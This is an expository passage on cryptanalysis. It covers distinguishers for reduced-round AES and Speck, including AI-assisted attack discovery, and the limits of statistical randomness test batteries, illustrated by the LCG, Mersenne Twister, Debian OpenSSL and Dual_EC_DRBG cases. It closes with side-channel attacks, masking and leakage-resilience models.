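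An integral distinguisher avoids this limit by following a set of plaintexts instead of a pair. Take 256 plaintexts that agree in 15 bytes and take every possible value in the remaining one:

1. After the first round, four bytes in one column each take every value once.
2. ShiftRows sends these four bytes to different columns, so after the second round all 16 bytes take every value once.
3. In the third round, MixColumns combines four such bytes. The results can repeat, but XORing any output byte over all 256 texts gives zero, because each of the four contributions XORs to zero.

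For a random permutation, all 16 sums are zero with probability about 2^(-128), so 256 queries are enough to break three rounds. To break four rounds, the attacker can use 2^32 plaintexts that take every combination of values in the four bytes that the first ShiftRows moves into one column. After one round, these form 2^24 sets of the kind above.

The first secret-key distinguisher for five rounds that works regardless of the key came in 2017. Grassi's *Mixture Differential Cryptanalysis* describes it as based on a "multiple-of-8" property. The attacker encrypts the same 2^32 plaintexts and counts the pairs of ciphertexts that agree in four particular bytes. For five-round AES, the count is always a multiple of 8.

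To see why, suppose two texts have the columns (a, b, c, d) and (a', b', c', d') after the first round and agree elsewhere. If all four entries differ, swapping some of them between the texts gives eight pairs, including the original. The next ShiftRows sends the four entries to different columns, so they first interact in the MixColumns step of the third round. That step is linear, so all eight pairs have the same difference after it. This difference determines whether the ciphertexts agree in the four bytes two rounds later, so the test counts either all eight pairs or none. Pairs that share some entries come in larger groups, whose sizes are also multiples of 8. A random permutation passes the test about one time in eight.

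Later attacks swap parts of individual pairs directly. *The Exchange Attack*, by Bardeh and Rønjom, distinguishes five rounds of AES with 2^30 chosen plaintexts and six rounds with 2^88.2. *Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES* (Yan, Tan and Qi, 2026) reduced the five-round figure to 2^27.2, or 2^23.3 with adaptively chosen plaintexts. Sun and colleagues found a six-round distinguisher that uses 2^106.8 random plaintexts instead of chosen ones.

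Two teams reported distinguishers for seven-round AES in May 2026. In *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for groups of four texts whose differences satisfy three conditions. A group satisfies them with probability 2^(-250.4) for seven-round AES, eight times the probability for a random permutation. The test needs 2^126.2 texts, about 29% of all possible blocks, and succeeds about 78% of the time. Yan and colleagues' seven-round distinguisher also needs fewer than all possible blocks.

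Some attacks need no knowledge of individual plaintexts. *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES* (Kara and Balıkçı, 2026) gives a distinguisher for five-round AES that uses only ciphertexts, provided the plaintext is English text in ASCII.

### A neural network that learned a test

In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Aron Gohr (2019) trains a neural network to distinguish reduced-round versions of Speck32/64 from random. He quotes Bruce Schneier, who wrote in a 2015 edition of his textbook that neural networks do not work well in "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography".

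Gohr generated a few million pairs of ciphertexts under random keys. In the real pairs, the plaintexts differed only in bit 6 of the left word, as in the example above. In the other pairs, the plaintexts had no fixed difference. The network took the 64 bits of the two ciphertexts as input and classified each pair as real or not.

*A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, by Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, describes the network's design. The network arranges the ciphertexts as four rows of 16 bits, and its first layer computes 32 combinations of the four bits at each position. Up to ten blocks of layers then combine neighbouring positions, with each block adding its result to its input. Three final layers produce a score between 0 and 1, which counts as "real" if it is at least 0.5. The network has about 100,000 parameters.

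For comparison, Gohr used a strong classical test. He computed the probability of every possible output difference for the chosen input difference, treating the rounds as independent. The test classifies a pair as "real" if its output difference is more likely under these probabilities than it would be for a random pair.

| Rounds | Difference table | Neural network | Network on masked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
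| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 50.7% |

For eight rounds, ordinary training failed, so Gohr trained the network in stages. It reached an accuracy of 51.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. With that bias of 0.014, the 1/e² rule implies that an attacker needs about 5,000 pairs for suggestive evidence and about 20,000 for near certainty.

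The last column, from Gerault's slides *AI VS Cryptanalysts*, is for a different task. Gohr XORed the same random 32-bit mask into both ciphertexts of a real pair and tested whether the network, without retraining, could tell masked pairs from unmasked ones. The mask does not change the difference between the ciphertexts, so the difference table could do no better than chance. The network did better, so it must have used more than the difference.

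Benamira and colleagues found that the network also relies on differences one and two rounds before the output. Anyone can compute the previous right word from a Speck ciphertext by XORing its two words and rotating the result. The previous left word depends on the key, but the ciphertext values make some differences in it more likely than others. A table of output differences does not include this information, and masking destroys it.

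To confirm the explanation, they built a test without machine learning. It guesses some bits of the last round key, partly decrypts the pair and looks up the result in a difference table for one round fewer. It matches the network's accuracy for five, six and seven rounds and runs faster. The network was therefore using differential cryptanalysis in a better way, which human analysts could also have found.

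The same network can help recover keys. The attacker guesses the last round key, decrypts one round and uses the network to score the result. On nine rounds with 64 chosen pairs, the correct key ranked first in 35.8% of 1,000 trials, compared with 13% for the difference table. Gohr extended the attack to 11 rounds, where it took about 15 minutes on one processor thread. That is the time of about 2^38 encryptions, compared with 2^46 for the previous best attack. Gohr chose the input difference and designed the overall attack by hand. Other researchers have since trained a network that distinguishes nine rounds.

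### Attacks by AI models and the remaining margins

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented a faster key-recovery attack on seven-round AES-128, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found almost entirely on its own. The earlier attack compares data from the cipher with a large precomputed table, and one stage repeats this comparison for each of 256 guesses. Claude found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 guesses, and then found ways to compute it efficiently.

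*An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes an attack that takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, down from 2^99. It still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts and succeeds about 63% of the time. Nobody can run the full attack, but the researchers recovered all 50 planted keys when they skipped the two parts that are infeasible at full scale. Using the attack to test whether a black box contains seven-round AES takes far less work than using the distinguishers from May.

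A day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which speeds up the same kind of attack. The AES S-box is based on inversion in a field of 256 elements. For four different elements a, b, c and d, the cross-ratio is

(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

Adding the same key to all four elements does not change their cross-ratio, since the key cancels in each difference. Inverting all four does not change it either, because 1/a − 1/c = (c − a)/(ac), and the extra factors cancel in the ratio. An attacker can therefore match cross-ratios on the two sides of the inversion without guessing the key.

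Claude made a larger improvement on LEA, a less studied cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. This improvement does not increase the number of broken rounds, because 13 rounds were already broken in theory.

The December 2026 margin for Ascon, the lightweight encryption scheme that NIST selected in 2023, is based on the rounds that mix the key into the state before encryption begins.

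| Cipher | Full rounds | Rounds broken | Margin | Cost of an attack on that many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2^105 plaintexts, about 2^90 steps |
| Speck32/64 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 2^30.3 plaintexts, 2^60.6 steps |
| Ascon-128 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2^64 blocks, about 2^96 steps |

The Speck figures come from Fluri and colleagues. Rohit and Sarkar (2021), in *Diving Deep into the Weak Keys of Round Reduced Ascon*, credit a paper from the same year with the first seven-round attacks on Ascon that stay within the cipher's limit of 2^64 blocks per key. Later work made these attacks faster without adding a round, and a differential-linear distinguisher from 2026 covers six rounds.

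These margins apply only when the key is secret, and hash functions built from seven-round AES-128 have no secret key. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find collisions in such hash functions, one of them in about nine seconds on a laptop.

### What a failed search proves

Claude found no attack in Anthropic's first attempts on AES. In one report, it wrote that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". The researchers told the model to look for new ideas and not to change the target, and it found the faster attack within days. The first result had shown only that those runs failed. Liu and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem, in which models give up when earlier papers describe a route as blocked, even if the obstacle applies only to one version of the attack.

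Human analysts can miss a test for years. Five-round AES has always had the multiple-of-8 property, which takes only 2^32 queries to test, but nobody published it until 16 years after AES became a standard. The designers' bound on sequences of differences was correct, but it ruled out a different family of tests.

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) draws more confidence from failed searches, suggesting that Claude's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may matter more than the attack it found. He argues that nearly all attacks on ciphers like AES are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored extensively. This is a good reason to expect further progress on AES to be slow. But he notes that most failed attempts go unpublished, so outsiders cannot check which tests researchers have tried. Even a complete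 list would not show whether an untried test would succeed.

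## Testing a generator with statistical test batteries

Each distinguisher in the previous section exploits the structure of one cipher. A statistical test battery is a fixed list of general tests that anyone can run on a stream of bits without knowing its source. To test a keyed function, the tester queries it at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and joins the outputs into one stream.

### How to run a battery

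1. Collect output from the generator, typically in sequences of a million bits.
2. For each test, compute a statistic, such as the number of 1s, whose distribution for random bits is known.
3. Convert it into a p-value, the probability that random bits would give a result at least as extreme.
4. Reject the generator if the p-value is too small, after allowing for the number of tests.

NIST publishes the best-known battery, SP 800-22. Its current edition, by Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), contains 15 tests. They measure properties such as the lengths of runs of identical bits, the frequencies of short patterns and how well the output compresses.

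The simplest is the frequency test, which checks whether 0s and 1s are about equally common. Count each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, and let S be the sum over all n bits. Then

p = erfc(|S| / √(2n))

where erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the area in the tails of a bell curve. The ten bits 1011010101 contain six 1s and four 0s, so S = 2 and p = 0.527. This is far above the usual threshold of 0.01, so the sample passes. The formula is a poor approximation for so few bits (the exact probability is 0.754), and NIST recommends using at least 100.

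NIST's longer example is the first 100 binary digits of π, of which 42 are 1s. S is therefore −16 and p is 0.110, so the sequence passes this test too. It also passes the runs test, with p = 0.501.

Each test is a distinguisher. With a threshold of 0.01, it rejects random bits 1% of the time. Its advantage against a generator is its rejection rate on the generator's output minus that 1%.

A battery runs so many tests that even a perfect generator will probably fail at least one by chance. NIST counts 161 tests in SP 800-22, including variants. If they were independent and each used a threshold of 0.01, perfectly random bits would fail at least one about 80% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00006. SP 800-22 instead applies each test to many sequences. Out of 1,000 random sequences, about 990 should pass, and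 fewer than 981 passes count as evidence against the generator. Each test's p-values should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007) introduced *TestU01*, a larger library with three main batteries. On their computer, SmallCrush took 14 seconds, Crush an hour and BigCrush five and a half hours. BigCrush uses about 2^38 numbers and computes 160 p-values. They count a result as a clear failure only if the p-value is within 10^(-10) of 0 or 1, so a perfect generator would fail about one BigCrush run in 30 million. If a p-value is merely suspicious, they repeat the test on new output. One generator had a p-value of 0.00007 on a random-walk test, but five repetitions gave 0.66, 0.86, 0.34, 0.10 and 0.22, so they attributed the first result to chance. If a generator has a real defect, the p-value moves rapidly towards 0 or 1 as the sample grows.

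A third package, PractRand, tests a continuous stream and reports results each time the amount of data doubles. It has no upper limit on the data it can test, according to ManKier's *Package practrand*, so a tester can run it until the generator fails or time runs out.

### Predicting generators that pass

L'Ecuyer and Simard ran their batteries on dozens of widely used generators. The table shows the number of clear failures for each of four generators and what an attacker needs to predict all its further output.

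| Generator | SmallCrush | Crush | BigCrush | Needed for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential, modulus 2^31 − 1 | 2 | 42 | not run | 1 output |
| Mersenne Twister | 0 | 2 | 2 | 624 outputs |
| Marsaglia's LFIB4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 256 outputs |
| AES in counter mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | the key |

LFIB4 does as well as AES, but each of its outputs is just the sum of four earlier ones, modulo 2^32:

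x_i = x_(i−55) + x_(i−119) + x_(i−179) + x_(i−256)

Anyone who has recorded 256 successive outputs can compute every later one with three additions.

A linear congruential generator computes each output from the previous one as x_(i+1) = a·x_i + c modulo m. An attacker who knows m but not a or c needs three successive outputs. Subtracting the equation for x_1 from the equation for x_2 gives x_2 − x_1 = a·(x_1 − x_0). The attacker can divide to find a, then compute c as x_1 − a·x_0.

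For example, let m = 101 and suppose the outputs are 5, 67 and 3. The differences are 62 and −64, which is 37 modulo 101. Since 62·44 = 2,728 = 27·101 + 1, dividing by 62 is the same as multiplying by 44. This gives a = 37·44 = 1,628, or 12 modulo 101, and c = 67 − 12·5 = 7. The next output is 12·3 + 7 = 43. If m is prime, the division works whenever the first two outputs differ. For other moduli, the attacker may need another output or two.

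The generator in the table has c = 0 and a published multiplier, so a single output is enough. It is also one of nine reference generators that come with SP 800-22. Saarinen (2022) examined all nine in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* and found none secure, although many pass the suite. One repeatedly cubes a 512-bit number modulo 2^512 and outputs each result in full, so the last byte of each 64-byte block repeats every 16 blocks. Comparing bytes 1,024 positions apart would reveal this, but Saarinen reports that the suite does not detect it.

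The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python, has a period of 2^19937 − 1. Its state is 624 words of 32 bits. Before outputting each word, it "tempers" the word by XORing it with shifted copies of itself in four steps. An attacker can undo each step. For instance, if y is the word before the last step, the output is y XOR (y shifted right by 18 places). The top 18 bits of the output are therefore the top 18 bits of y, and XORing the top 14 of them into the lowest 14 bits of the output recovers the rest of y.

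Undoing the tempering on 624 successive outputs, or 2,496 bytes, therefore gives the attacker the complete state. The generator computes each new word from three of the previous 624 by a fixed public rule, so the attacker can compute every later output. If a program discards part of each output, the attacker can still recover the state by collecting more outputs and solving linear equations.

The Mersenne Twister's two failures are on tests of linear complexity, the length of the shortest linear recurrence that generates a sequence. SP 800-22 includes such a test but recommends blocks of 500 to 5,000 bits, which are too short to detect the Mersenne Twister's recurrence of length 19,937. Detecting it requires a block of about 40,000 bits. Saarinen also objects that the test is misconceived for cryptography, because an attacker can solve a plain linear recurrence of any practical length.

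Designers of fast generators for simulation generally accept this limitation. In *A PRNG Shootout*, Vigna says his generator xoshiro256++ passes every test he and his co-author know of, but warns that it is not cryptographically secure. He advises using a cipher such as AES in counter mode unless there is a good reason not to.

### Debian's missing seed

A generator with a sound algorithm can still be predictable if it has too few possible seeds. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed two lines from its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged them. One of those lines mixed the random seed into the generator's state. After the change, the only input that still varied was the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values.

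The generator still scrambled its state with the hash function SHA-1, so any one stream of output looked random. But for a given type of processor and key, the affected machines could together generate only about 32,768 different keys. An attacker could compute the full list in advance and try each one. The developer Luciano Bello discovered the fault in 2008, and users had to replace every key they had generated with the faulty generator.

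Running SP 800-22 on 1,000 sequences from separate runs would not have revealed the problem, because the suite computes its p-values for each sequence separately. It would have missed the identical sequences, of which there would have been about 15 pairs if the process IDs were evenly spread. Comparing keys from different machines reveals such faults. In 2012, researchers who scanned the internet worked out the private keys of about 64,000 secure servers, because faulty generators had produced keys that shared a prime factor.

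### Dual_EC_DRBG's secret number

NIST standardised the generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together, and sP stands for P added to itself s times. Recovering s from P and sP is the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows how to do it efficiently without a quantum computer. From a secret state s, the generator produces output as follows:

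1. Compute sP and take its first coordinate, t, as the new state.
2. Compute tQ, drop the top 16 bits of its first coordinate, and output the other 240.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. After seeing one output, this person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and reconstruct the candidates for tQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d·tQ = tP, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. The person can use the next output to identify the right candidate, and can then predict every later output.

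The cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had placed a backdoor in the standard, and NIST removed the generator the following year. No battery could include the test that exposes this backdoor, because running it requires d. Researchers had also found a small bias in the output. Dropping more bits would have hidden the bias, but the holder of d could still have used the backdoor by trying more possibilities.

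Saarinen suspects a similar backdoor in another generator, Micali–Schnorr, whose security depends on a large number being hard to factor. A 2011 international standard supplies default numbers for the generator without disclosing their factors.

### Yao's theorem

A generator is next-bit unpredictable if, for every position i, no efficient algorithm can guess bit i of its output from the first i − 1 bits with probability noticeably above 1/2. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this holds exactly when no efficient test can distinguish the output from random bits.

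A predictor gives a test that compares its prediction for bit i with the actual bit. The two agree half the time for random bits and more often for the generator's output.

For the converse, suppose a test D distinguishes n bits of output from n random bits with advantage a. The earlier argument for one-bit functions also turns D into a predictor, with the output bits in place of the function's answers. For some position i, the predictor guesses bit i from the bits before it with probability at least 1/2 + a/n.

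If a test has advantage 0.1 on a million bits, the theorem only guarantees a predictor that guesses the next bit correctly with probability 0.5000001. A failed test proves that the generator has a defect, but it does not necessarily give an attacker a practical way to predict the output.

The theorem requires that no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from random bits, but a battery contains only a fixed, finite list of tests. A designer who knows the list can build a generator that runs the battery on its own output and discards whatever fails. An easier way to pass is to run AES in counter mode with a key of all zeros and publish the key. The battery's results do not depend on who knows the key, but anyone can now compute the entire stream. An efficient test can therefore detect this generator by encrypting the same counter values and comparing the results with the output.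 Adding that test to the battery would help only until the designer published a different key.

### NIST's revision of SP 800-22

The 2010 edition already warns that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis and that no finite set of tests is complete. Researchers and vendors still presented a pass as their only evidence of security. Saarinen urged NIST to withdraw the document, calling it "not just irrelevant but actively harmful".

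NIST began a review in August 2021 and decided in April 2022 to revise the document rather than withdraw it. The first aim listed in NIST (2022) was to clarify the suite's purpose, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". Other aims included aligning the terminology with NIST's newer standards, responding to technical suggestions and improving the software. NIST had not yet started a draft.

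More than four years later, NIST has not published a draft of the revision. Its *Crypto Publication Review Project*, updated in November 2026, does not list SP 800-22 as under review, because the review ended with the 2022 decision. The 2010 edition remains available, along with test software that NIST describes as experimental. *Testing the Tests* (2025) documents further problems for the revision to fix, including imprecise probability constants, errors in the worked examples and bugs in the software.

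### How to evaluate a generator

An evaluator should start with the design. For the deterministic part, Saarinen recommends a proof that breaking the generator would also mean breaking an established function such as AES or SHA-2. According to NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs*, the standard that once included Dual_EC_DRBG now specifies generators based on hash functions and block ciphers. The evaluator should also ask who chose any public constants and whether those constants could hide a trapdoor.

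The evaluator checks the implementation by feeding it chosen seeds and comparing the output with published answers. Running this check on Debian's seeding code would have shown that changing the seed no longer changed the output.

The seed has to come from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and its unpredictability has to be estimated at that source. NIST measures it as min-entropy, which is −log2 of the probability of the most likely value. If a source produces independent bits that are 1 with probability 0.6, each has −log2(0.6) ≈ 0.74 bits of min-entropy, so collecting 256 bits of min-entropy takes 348 raw bits. This source would fail the frequency test on any long sample, but its output is usable once a hash function has condensed it. Debian's generator had at most 15 bits of min-entropy, even though its output looked random.

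The evaluator needs access to the raw noise, since hashing makes even a constant source look random. The evaluator also needs a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the physical process produces randomness and how temperature or voltage might affect it. Statistical tests can then check whether the source matches the model when the device starts and while it is running.

L'Ecuyer and Simard think cryptographic generators need empirical testing even more than other generators do, because their nonlinear design makes the uniformity of their output harder to analyse. Saarinen thinks checking the algorithm against known answers is much more useful than such testing. A battery is still worth running because it takes little effort and can catch gross faults, such as a stuck bit or an error in the code that packs the output, but a pass should not count as evidence that the generator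 is secure.

The same caution applies to generators based on quantum physics. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on new guidance from the European standards body ETSI on monitoring these devices and protecting them against failures and tampering, as well as testing them.

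## Protecting and probing a device that leaks more than its answers

The definition of a pseudorandom function covers only the function's answers. A device that computes the function also takes time, draws power and moves data in and out of a memory cache, all in ways that can depend on the key. An attacker who measures these side channels may recover the key even if no efficient querier can distinguish the function from random from its answers alone.

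In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that running time alone can reveal a secret exponent. A program that computes g^e typically squares repeatedly and does one extra multiplication for each 1 in the binary form of e, so an attacker who times many runs can work out e bit by bit.

In 2005, Daniel Bernstein recovered a server's AES key by timing its replies from another computer. AES software often stores the S-box, the cipher's byte-substitution table, in memory and looks up position p XOR k, where p is a plaintext byte and k a key byte. Some positions take longer to read because they are not in the cache. If position j is slow, replies are slowest on average when p = j XOR k. Bernstein found the slow positions by timing an identical server whose key he knew. The value of p that drew the slowest replies from the target then gave him k = j XOR p.

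Power measurements reveal more about a device than its answers do. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun define a trace as the set of power measurements taken during one cryptographic operation. A one-millisecond operation sampled five million times per second gives a trace of 5,000 points. A single trace from a smart card clearly showed all 16 rounds of DES, and a closer view showed the key registers rotating once in the second round and twice in the third.

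### Recovering an AES key from power traces

Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, assume that a chip's power use depends on how many bits change from some fixed earlier state. If that state is all zeros, the count is the number of 1s in the new value, called its Hamming weight. In the first round of AES, the device XORs each plaintext byte with a key byte and sends the result through the S-box. The attack recovers one key byte at a time:

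1. Record a trace for each of N random plaintexts.
2. Guess the first key byte. For each plaintext, compute the S-box output under that guess and take its Hamming weight as the predicted power.
3. Compute the correlation between the N predictions and the N measurements at each point in time, and keep the largest.
4. Repeat for all 256 guesses. The right one should give the highest correlation.
5. Use the same traces for the other 15 bytes, then check the full key against a known plaintext and ciphertext.

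Suppose a plaintext byte is 01010011. If the key byte is 00000000, the S-box output is 11101101, which has weight 6. If the key byte is 01010011, the S-box receives zero and returns 01100011, which has weight 4. Over many plaintexts, only the weights computed from the right guess predict the measurements well.

The attack checks each key byte separately, so it tests 16·256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. A querier who sees only ciphertexts cannot do this, because every ciphertext byte depends on the whole key.

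If a circuit computes all 16 S-boxes at once, the other 15 bytes act as noise. One byte accounts for a sixteenth of the variation in total Hamming weight, so even a perfect measurement has a correlation of only 1/4 with the right guess. A correlation estimated from N traces varies by about 1/√N. For the true correlation ρ to be five times as large as this variation, the attacker needs N = 25/ρ², which is 400 traces for ρ = 1/4 and 2,500 for ρ = 0.1.

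Measured trace counts are similar. On a parallel AES circuit from a public contest, one attack needed 2,755 traces to reach a stable 80% success rate. Momin, Standaert and Verhamme (2025), in *Primitive-Level vs. Implementation-Level DPA Security*, studied the unprotected AES circuit in an ordinary microcontroller. A single trace gave roughly 0.02 bits of information about the most exposed key bytes, so recovering such a byte takes hundreds of traces.

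### Constant-time code and masking

In constant-time code, secrets never affect which instruction runs next or which memory address the program reads. This stops timing attacks like Kocher's on exponents and Bernstein's on AES. For AES, the program can read the whole S-box at every lookup, which takes 256 reads instead of one, or compute the S-box with logical operations. But the power attack still works because the processor still handles the same secret values.

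Masking makes the power attack harder. To mask a secret bit b, the device draws a random bit r and stores the shares r and b XOR r. Each share is random on its own, so the attacker has to combine measurements of both, which also combines their noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance that the secret value causes in a measurement, divided by the variance of the noise. When this ratio is small, the number of traces the attacker needs grows roughly as its inverse raised to the number of shares. With a ratio of 0.01, each extra share multiplies the number of traces by about 100.

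The device can XOR two masked values share by share. To AND them, it has to multiply every share of one by every share of the other and add fresh random bits, so d shares need d² products. A circuit can accidentally recombine shares, for example when signals arrive at a gate at slightly different times.

Momin and colleagues found such a weakness in a certified, protected AES circuit, which appears to use two shares, added noise and timing variation. It takes 528 clock cycles per encryption, compared with 11 for the unprotected circuit. They spent a month collecting measurements and another two months finding an attack. After about ten million encryptions (10,000 traces, each averaged over 1,024 repetitions), the attack typically ranked the correct key among the 2^80 most likely. They reported the flaw to the manufacturer.

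Adding shares does not help if there is too little noise. *t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) presents a single-trace attack on a post-quantum component with tenth-order masking. The component had a security proof, but in a model where the attacker learns a limited number of intermediate values exactly and nothing about the rest. In a real device, every share leaks something. Proofs that start from noisy measurements describe real devices better. These proofs usually go through a model in which each value leaks completely with some small probability, but *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs* (Béguinot, Brian and Masure, 2026) avoids this step.

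### Limiting the plaintexts per key

Frequent re-keying limits how much an attacker can measure under any one encryption key. The device derives a temporary key from its master key and a public random number, and encrypts only a little data with that temporary key. The cipher then has to resist only an attacker with traces for one or a few plaintexts. The function that derives the temporary keys still uses the master key every time, so it needs stronger protection. *Towards Fresh Re-Keying with Leakage-Resilient PRFs* proposes using a tree-based pseudorandom function to derive the temporary keys.

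In the version Momin and colleagues tested, each stage of the tree uses b bits of the input to select one of 2^b public plaintexts. The device encrypts that plaintext with AES under the current key to produce the next key. With b = 1, each key in the tree encrypts only two different plaintexts, however many inputs the attacker queries. The attacker can repeat a query to average out the noise, but this gives no new plaintexts.

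Security then depends on how much a noise-free trace reveals. If a parallel circuit reveals only that a 128-bit state contains 64 ones, about 2^124 states remain possible. A small processor that handles one byte at a time reveals the number of ones in each byte. Medwed, Standaert and Joux broke such constructions on an 8-bit microcontroller.

On the unprotected parallel circuit, the cost depends on b as follows:

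| Input bits per stage | Plaintexts per key | AES calls | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128 | 1,408 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 704 |
| 3 | 8 | 43 | 473 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 352 |

For a target of 2^96 remaining keys, Momin and colleagues found the tree with up to four bits per stage about as secure as the protected circuit. With three or four bits per stage, the tree also takes fewer cycles than the protected circuit, which needs 528. They are more confident in the tree result because further averaging and more data barely improved their attack on the tree, while their attack on the protected circuit was still improving.

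Masking leaves AES unchanged, so a protected device can communicate with an unprotected one. With the tree, both sides have to compute the slower function. Combining the two defences gains little, since an attacker who repeats queries to the tree averages away the noise that masking needs.

### Proving security against leakage

A leakage-resilient pseudorandom function still looks random on new inputs after the attacker has measured the device on others. In the security game, the attacker can query two oracles but may not send the same input to both. One returns F_K(x) together with leakage f(K, x). The other evaluates either F_K or a random function and does not leak. In the bounded-leakage model, f can be any efficiently computable function that returns at most λ bits.

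In *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, Dziembowski and Pietrzak studied a stream cipher under this kind of leakage. The cipher updates its secret state at every step. The attacker chooses a new f for each step and gets λ bits each time, so the total leakage has no limit. But updating the state does not protect it if f receives the whole state. Suppose the state has 256 bits and λ = 1. The current state determines all later ones, so at step j the attacker can choose an f that computes the state after step 256 and returns its j-th bit. After 256 steps, the attacker has that entire state.

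Dziembowski and Pietrzak therefore assume that only computation leaks, meaning the leakage function f receives only the memory the current step uses. Their cipher keeps its secrets in two parts and uses them alternately. When f receives one part, it cannot compute future states, because they also depend on the other part.

A pseudorandom function has a further problem because its key never changes. An attacker who could choose a new leakage function f for each query could read the key one bit at a time. Dodis and Pietrzak's *Leakage-Resilient Pseudorandom Functions and Side-Channel Attacks on Feistel Networks* therefore fixes f in advance and lets each step of the computation leak separately. Faust, Pietrzak and Schipper's *Practical Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography* simplifies this construction. At level i of the tree, the device applies a weak pseudorandom function to a public random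 value p_i under the current key, and the next input bit selects which half of the output becomes the next key. This is secure if the attacker fixes both f and all the inputs before seeing the public values.

If the attacker can choose inputs later, it can again obtain leakage about a future computation. Suppose f also receives the current node's position in the tree, and that positions just above the leaves are as long as the public values. At such a node, f computes the left child's key, uses it to apply the weak function to the node's position instead of the last public value p, and returns the first λ bits. These bits are useless at almost every node. But once the attacker knows p, it can query p followed by 1. The path passes through the node at position p, where f leaks the start of the answer to p followed by 0, which the attacker never queried. Faust and colleagues call this attack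 artificial, but it rules out a proof for adaptive inputs in their model.

Feistel networks fail with much simpler leakage. Suppose each query also reveals the Hamming weight of every round function's input. Dodis and Pietrzak show how to invert an r-round network on 2n-bit blocks with 4·(n + 1)^(r−2) forward queries, even if the round functions are truly random. For 128-bit blocks and four rounds, that is 16,900 queries, while an attacker without leakage needs about 2^32.

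The positive results give no concrete assurance at ordinary key lengths, as Faust and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker's advantage against the weak function is at most 2^(-40), their analysis of a single step allows ten bits of leakage, but it divides the running time of the attackers it covers by about 2^200, so with a 128-bit key it covers no attackers.

In *Implementing “Practical leakage-resilient symmetric cryptography”*, Bernstein programmed their block cipher, a three-round Feistel network built from such trees. By his reading of the design, encrypting 64 bytes takes 774 AES calls instead of four. The encryption took nearly a million cycles on his laptop. He called the cipher's security against real side-channel attacks "unclear", because evaluating it requires testing an implementation.

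### Whether the models describe real devices

In *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions*, Standaert, Pereira and Yu argue that hardware engineers can hardly meet the bounded-leakage assumption. They cite an attack that used 200,000 traces and more than 1.5 gigabits of data, or roughly a kilobyte per trace, compared with 16 bytes for an AES-128 key.

Defenders of the model had answered that a trace can be any length if it removes only a few bits of uncertainty about the next key. Standaert and colleagues reply that even a very simple trace removes too many. They estimate that a trace revealing only the Hamming weight of the AES state after each of ten rounds removes about seven bits per round, which leaves 58 of 128. Anyone given a candidate key can check it against the whole trace, but real attackers have to guess the key a byte at a time, so they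 can't use most of this information. A hardware designer therefore has to do more to satisfy the assumption than to stop the known attacks.

They proposed assuming instead that someone without the key can produce convincing fake traces using the same hardware. Their simulator encrypts the real plaintext under a random key and keeps the first half of the trace. It then records an encryption under the same random key that ends in the real ciphertext, and appends the second half of that trace. Jake Longo and colleagues detected the fakes, because noise in neighbouring samples is correlated and the join breaks the correlation. Deprez, Momin and Standaert, in *Simulatable Leakage, Revisited* (2026), confirmed this on two generations of chips and found that lower clock speeds help only marginally.

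Theorists have meanwhile made the bounded-leakage model more relevant to noisy devices. Brian, Faonio and colleagues proved in *The Mother of All Leakages* that a single bounded leak is enough to simulate noisy leakage, up to a small error. A scheme that tolerates the short leak therefore also tolerates the long noisy trace. Obremski, Ribeiro and colleagues reduced the noise this requires by several orders of magnitude in *Improved Reductions from Noisy to Bounded and Probing Leakages via Hockey-Stick Divergences*. *Simulating Noisy Leakage with Bounded Leakage* (Béguinot, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for correlations within a trace, according to Deprez and colleagues.

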